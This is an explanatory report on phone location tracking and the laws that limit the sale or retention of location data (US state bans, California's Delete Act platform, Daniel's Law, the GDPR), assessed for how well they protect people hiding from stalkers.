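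Advertisers use identifiers to choose who sees an advertisement and to check whether it led to a sale. Publishers use the advertising income to offer free apps. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), a study of iPhone apps, raised the possibility that Apple's change would lead to more paid apps and in-app purchases, which would hurt poorer users most.

In 2021, eight media and advertising associations filed a legal complaint in Germany about Apple's power, according to *Anticompetitive Effects of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework* (2026) by ZAW, the German advertising federation. ZAW argues that Apple restricts how other companies deal with their own users while favouring its own advertising business.

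Germany's competition authority largely agreed about the unequal treatment. In August 2026 it made Apple promise to use more neutral wording and let developers explain the benefits of personalised advertising in up to 4,000 characters (iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026)). But its president said Apple may protect users more than the law requires, and that the aim was to give users a free choice rather than to increase consent. The finding against Apple therefore doesn't support a right to track people who refuse.

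Advertisers can measure their advertisements without an ID for each phone. Apple's own system can confirm that an advertisement led someone to install an app without revealing which phone it was, so its reports are of no use to a stalker. They are also less useful to advertisers, because they arrive late and contain less detail.

The history of the iPhone suggests that letting users and developers change privacy settings is not enough, though companies often point to this option when answering privacy complaints. From 2012 Apple let people opt out of ad tracking. Rijo writes that few did, although the 72.6% figure implies that more than a quarter of US users already could not be tracked by advertisers. Once apps had to ask before tracking, most people refused.

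App developers also tend to keep an SDK's default settings, according to several studies cited by EFF. Safe defaults protect people who don't have time to check the settings in every app, such as a woman who has just left an abusive partner.

In this table, "banned" means that Apple's rules forbid something after a refusal but the phone does not prevent it.

| Route | Approximate location | Location only during use | Refusing Apple's prompt | Deleting Android's advertising ID | Timeline kept on the phone |
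|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates sent by SDKs and in auctions | blurred | fewer | some uses banned | open | open |
| Direct sale to a broker by the app's owner | blurred | fewer | banned | open | open |
| Matching by advertising ID | open | open | closed | closed for new records | open |
| Fingerprinting | open | open | banned | open | open |
| IP address | open | open | open | open | open |
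| Location measured by the carrier | open | open | open | open | open |
| Timeline on Google's servers | open | open | open | open | closed, except for encrypted backups |

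## Laws that ban the sale of location data or let people delete it

Phone settings limit what a phone sends in the future, but only a law can make brokers delete the records they already hold or stop selling them. Several US states ban the sale of precise location data, California and New Jersey let some or all residents have their details removed, and the European Union regulates nearly every commercial use of personal data.

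### The gap in US federal law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of records, such as medical files and credit reports, and the FTC's orders bind only the brokers it has pursued. A 2024 law bans brokers from selling Americans' precise locations to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control, but it does not restrict sales to other private buyers in the United States.

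In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates financial companies, proposed a rule that would have closed part of the gap. Credit bureaus sell the identifying details at the top of a credit file, including name, address and social security number. The rule would have treated these details as part of the credit report, so companies could have sold them only for purposes that credit-reporting law permits, such as deciding on a loan. The social security number that Docusearch sold to Amy Boyer's killer came from this part of a credit file.

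The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025 under new leadership, saying such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time. The rule would have done little about phone locations or property records, but it would have cut off one commercial source of current addresses.

The Constitution doesn't stop private buyers from purchasing location data, because it restrains the government rather than private buyers. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment when they use a geofence warrant to obtain Google's Location History. A geofence warrant is an order to hand over data on phones that were in a given area at a given time. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, refused to exempt short periods or data that a company stores for its users. Resch explains that the Court left a lower court to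 decide whether the warrant in this case was valid. The Court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to buy similar records from a broker, and Congress has not enacted proposals to require one.

### State bans on selling locations

Bans on selling precise location data took effect in Maryland in 2025, in Oregon in January 2026 and in Virginia in July 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Joins Oregon, Maryland With Geolocation Data Sale Ban* (2026). New Jersey's legislature introduced and passed a ban within two days in June.

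| State | In force | What counts as a sale | Scope and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 2025 | An exchange for money or anything else of value | Companies above a size threshold |
| Oregon | 1 January 2026 | An exchange for money or anything else of value | Exceptions for some communications and utility uses |
| Virginia | 1 July 2026 | An exchange for money only | Exceptions for transfers to affiliates and in mergers, among others |
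| New Jersey | 30 June 2026 | An exchange for money or anything else of value | Sellers of any size, but with exemptions for some financial companies and credit bureaus |

All four laws treat a location as precise if it places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet, or about 533 metres. The area of that circle is

π × (0.533 km)² ≈ 0.89 km².

A broker may still sell positions less precise than this. A circle of that size holds thousands of people in a dense city but may hold only two in open countryside. A former partner who recognised a woman's movements in the less precise data could still learn which town she had moved to, and which part of it.

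How a law defines a sale matters just as much. Virginia's definition is narrower than Maryland's and Oregon's, according to Hunton's *Virginia Bans Sale of Geolocation Data*. A developer who gives location data to an SDK's maker in return for free software may not be selling it under Virginia law. The losing bidders in an advertising auction receive a phone's coordinates without paying, so Virginia's ban may not cover that disclosure either. Connecticut's ban, in force since October 2026, also restricts sharing, transferring and giving access to the data, according to Proskauer.

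Even a broad ban on sale doesn't stop a company from keeping the location data it collects. Maryland forbids companies to collect or store precise locations unless this is "strictly necessary" for a product the customer requested. Oregon has no limit beyond its ban on sale, according to EFF's comparison of the state laws. A company there could collect years of location history for its own advertising, and a hacker could then steal it, as one stole location data from Gravy Analytics.

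The bans avoid one weakness of the Kochava order, which relies on a list of sensitive places. They cover a friend's house or a coffee shop as well as a clinic. EFF prefers the bans because a broker that hides only the clinic can still sell the route to the edge of the protected area, and a buyer can guess the destination from that route.

State attorneys general enforce the bans. EFF found that none of the laws in Maryland, Oregon, Virginia, New Jersey and Connecticut expressly lets individuals sue, so a woman whose location a broker sold illegally has to hope that an official takes up her case. The threat of a penalty may still deter brokers, especially in New Jersey, where the fine is $50,000 per record. Brandmeyer, in *Data Brokers & Beyond*, explains that it applies both to data brokers and to companies that sell their own customers' data to them. The average phone in Kochava's feed had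 more than 90 positions a day. If each position counted as a record, selling one day of one phone's movements could cost

90 × $50,000 = $4.5 million.

Other states are divided. Delaware's governor signed a law in September 2026 that bans selling sensitive data unless the sale is "strictly necessary" for something the customer requested, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). In Massachusetts, both chambers passed privacy bills and appointed a committee in June to reconcile them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a ban on such sales in September 2026, calling it "a step too far" (Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*). Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* lists stalking among the harms the bill would have reduced.

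A complete ban prevents people from selling their location data even if they want to. But few people knowingly choose to sell it, because consent screens like the one Kochava showed a customer don't name the brokers who will receive the data.

### California's deletion platform

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets brokers sell personal data until someone objects, but it makes objecting much easier. In January 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened a free website called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). It sends one request to every registered broker, more than 600 of them by the agency's count. The process works as follows:

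1. A California resident confirms where she lives and enters details such as her name, email address and phone number.
2. Each broker has to check the platform for new requests at least every 45 days. This duty began on 1 August 2026.
3. The broker compares hashed versions of the details with its own files. It then has up to 45 days to delete what matches, including location data and conclusions drawn about the person.
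4. It reports the result to the platform, and has to keep deleting any new data it acquires about her.

Matching deletion requests to records is a particular problem for location brokers. A broker whose file lists positions by advertising ID cannot match them to a name or email address without a table linking the two. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) suggests adding the advertising ID to the request. Someone who plans to delete the ID from their phone should copy it first, or they may lose the best means of finding their old records.

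By late November more than 600,000 Californians were using DROP, and brokers had made over 200 deletions per user on average, according to Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*. That comes to more than 120 million deletions. However, brokers report the deletions themselves, and Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, notes that the agency did not explain in its announcement how it counts them. The average also does not show whether brokers that deleted nothing for a user had no data on her or failed to recognise her. In June, The Markup asked readers to help test whether brokers comply, in *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026).

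Under the law, CalPrivacy can fine brokers $200 per person per day for ignoring deletion requests, so a broker that ignored all 600,000 could in theory owe $120 million a day (Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*). Actual fines can be far smaller. In September 2026, a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, which equals 182 days at the $200 daily rate for that offence (Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*). A month earlier, CalPrivacy settled with an Iowa broker that allegedly failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

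Independent audits would provide better evidence than brokers' own reports, but they do not begin until 2028. Brokers must declare in the public register whether they collect precise locations and whether they have sold data to governments, foreign actors or developers of generative AI. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some brokers have given false answers.

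Connecticut has to open a similar platform by July 2028, and its brokers will start using it that October.

### Daniel's Law and the right to publish an address

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020 after the attack on Judge Esther Salas's family. It protects current and former judges, prosecutors and police officers, among others, and close relatives who live with them. A company that gets a written request from one of them has ten business days to stop disclosing that person's home address or unlisted phone number. If it doesn't, the person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A 2023 amendment let people transfer their claims to someone else, and Atlas Data Privacy Corporation used it to sue 151 companies on behalf of about 19,000 people.

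The companies replied that the law violates freedom of speech. An address is true information, often from a public record, and the US Supreme Court has rarely let states punish people for publishing true facts they obtained lawfully. To punish such publication, a state generally needs an interest "of the highest order" and a law that restricts no more speech than necessary.

In November 2024 Harvey Bartle, the federal judge hearing the cases, refused to strike down Daniel's Law. He found the safety of officials important enough to justify the law, and read it as penalising only companies that are at least negligent. The companies appealed.

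The journalist Charles Kratovil learned from public records that New Brunswick's police director lived in Cape May, about two hours away, and wanted to publish his street address. In June 2025, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* that the state could forbid this. Kratovil could still report that the director lived in Cape May, which was what mattered to the public.

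That distinction is useful well beyond journalism, because a stalker needs the street and house number and the public seldom does. But not all courts agree, and in August 2025 a federal court in West Virginia struck down that state's similar law. A much wider law would also do more to hinder the legitimate customers of people-search sites, such as lawyers who have to deliver court papers.

The current law leaves out most stalking victims. For example, a nurse who has fled a violent husband can use it only if she or a relative she lives with has a protected job.

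### The GDPR and location brokers

The EU's GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, whatever the person's job and whether or not anyone sells the data. It lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify people.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to IP addresses in *Breyer v Germany* in 2016. A website operator had logged its visitors' changing IP addresses, but only their internet providers knew whose they were. The court held that the addresses could still be personal data because the operator could legally get the names, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. Identification would not count as reasonably likely if the law forbade it. On this reasoning, a broker cannot avoid the GDPR just by keeping names in a separate file, and the regulation also covers a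 location trace that ends at the same house every night.

A company needs a legal ground to hold personal data, and to sell people's locations it usually needs their consent. People can ask for a copy of their data, object to its use or have it deleted. If a company cannot tell which records belong to someone, it may ask that person for more details, such as an advertising ID.

Regulators have used these rules against several companies that handle location data. In 2018 France's CNIL ordered three advertising companies, Teemo, Fidzup and Vectaury, to stop using phone locations without valid consent. It closed the cases without fines after the companies changed their practices. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, fined Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data, including locations, with advertisers. A court in Oslo upheld the fine in 2024.

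The trade in location data continued despite these laws. The EU's law is the broadest, but reporters still obtained billions of phone positions recorded in Germany, free of charge, for the Databroker Files, so the law's main weakness is enforcement.

### What someone in hiding could use

The table applies each law to four situations that a victim may face.

| | State bans on sale | Delete Act | Daniel's Law | GDPR |
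|---|---|---|---|---|
| A people-search site lists her address from public records | Usually no help | The site may keep the public record | Must remove it, if she is covered | She can object or ask for deletion |
| AI infers where she lives | Unclear | Covers inferences that brokers hold | Covers disclosure of the address, if she is covered | Covers inferences by companies |
| The broker is abroad | Hard to enforce | Hard to enforce | Hard to enforce | Applies if it monitors people in the EU, but hard to enforce |
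| She wants to act before he finds her | She cannot start a case herself | Up to 90 days | Ten business days, if she is covered | Usually one month, for each company she contacts |

Bans on selling location data do little about people-search sites because they cover phone positions, not entries in a property register. State privacy laws also generally exclude publicly available information. According to EPIC's *Connecticut Enacts Third Update to CT Data Privacy Act* (2026), Connecticut has narrowed its exclusion, which may bring more of these sites under its law. Under California's Delete Act, a people-search site must delete an address it bought from a marketing company but can keep the same address if it comes from a government record. A woman who owns her home may therefore gain less from the act's deletion platform than one who rents, because property records can list her address.

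The GDPR has no general exception for public information, but countries can make exceptions to protect free expression. In Sweden, people-search sites have long listed residents' addresses and birthdays under publishing certificates, which give the sites constitutional protection.

Most of these laws barely address AI that works out a location from other clues. Virginia's definition covers information "derived from technology" that directly identifies where someone is, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. That could include a model's estimate from a photograph if a company sold it, although lawmakers mainly had phone data in mind. The GDPR is clearer about inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation gets the same protection as data that states it openly. But deletion rights apply to stored records,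 and a chatbot that deduces an address only when a user asks may have no record to delete. A stalker who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't sell data and isn't a broker, so only criminal laws, such as those against stalking, are likely to apply to him.

Any of these laws would be hard to enforce against brokers abroad. California can pursue companies in Iowa and Virginia because other US states generally enforce its judgments. But a broker with no office or assets in the United States can ignore a fine, much as Clearview has resisted a British fine for more than four years. Regulators could instead act against the local apps and auction companies that supply such brokers, as Norway did with Grindr.

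Deletion laws let a stalking victim have her data removed, but they work slowly. In California, up to 45 days can pass before a broker collects her request and another 45 before it deletes her data. A stalker who buys her address in the meantime keeps it. The GDPR's one-month deadline is shorter, but she has to write to each company separately and may not know which ones hold her data. A ban on sale protects her even if she has never heard of data brokers, as long as the brokers obey it.

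Most US states also run address confidentiality programmes for victims of stalking and domestic violence. These programmes give victims a substitute address to use with public agencies and forward their post from it, which keeps their real address out of many of the records that people-search sites copy. The programmes generally do not cover older records, so it is best to join before registering to vote or renewing a driving licence at the new address.
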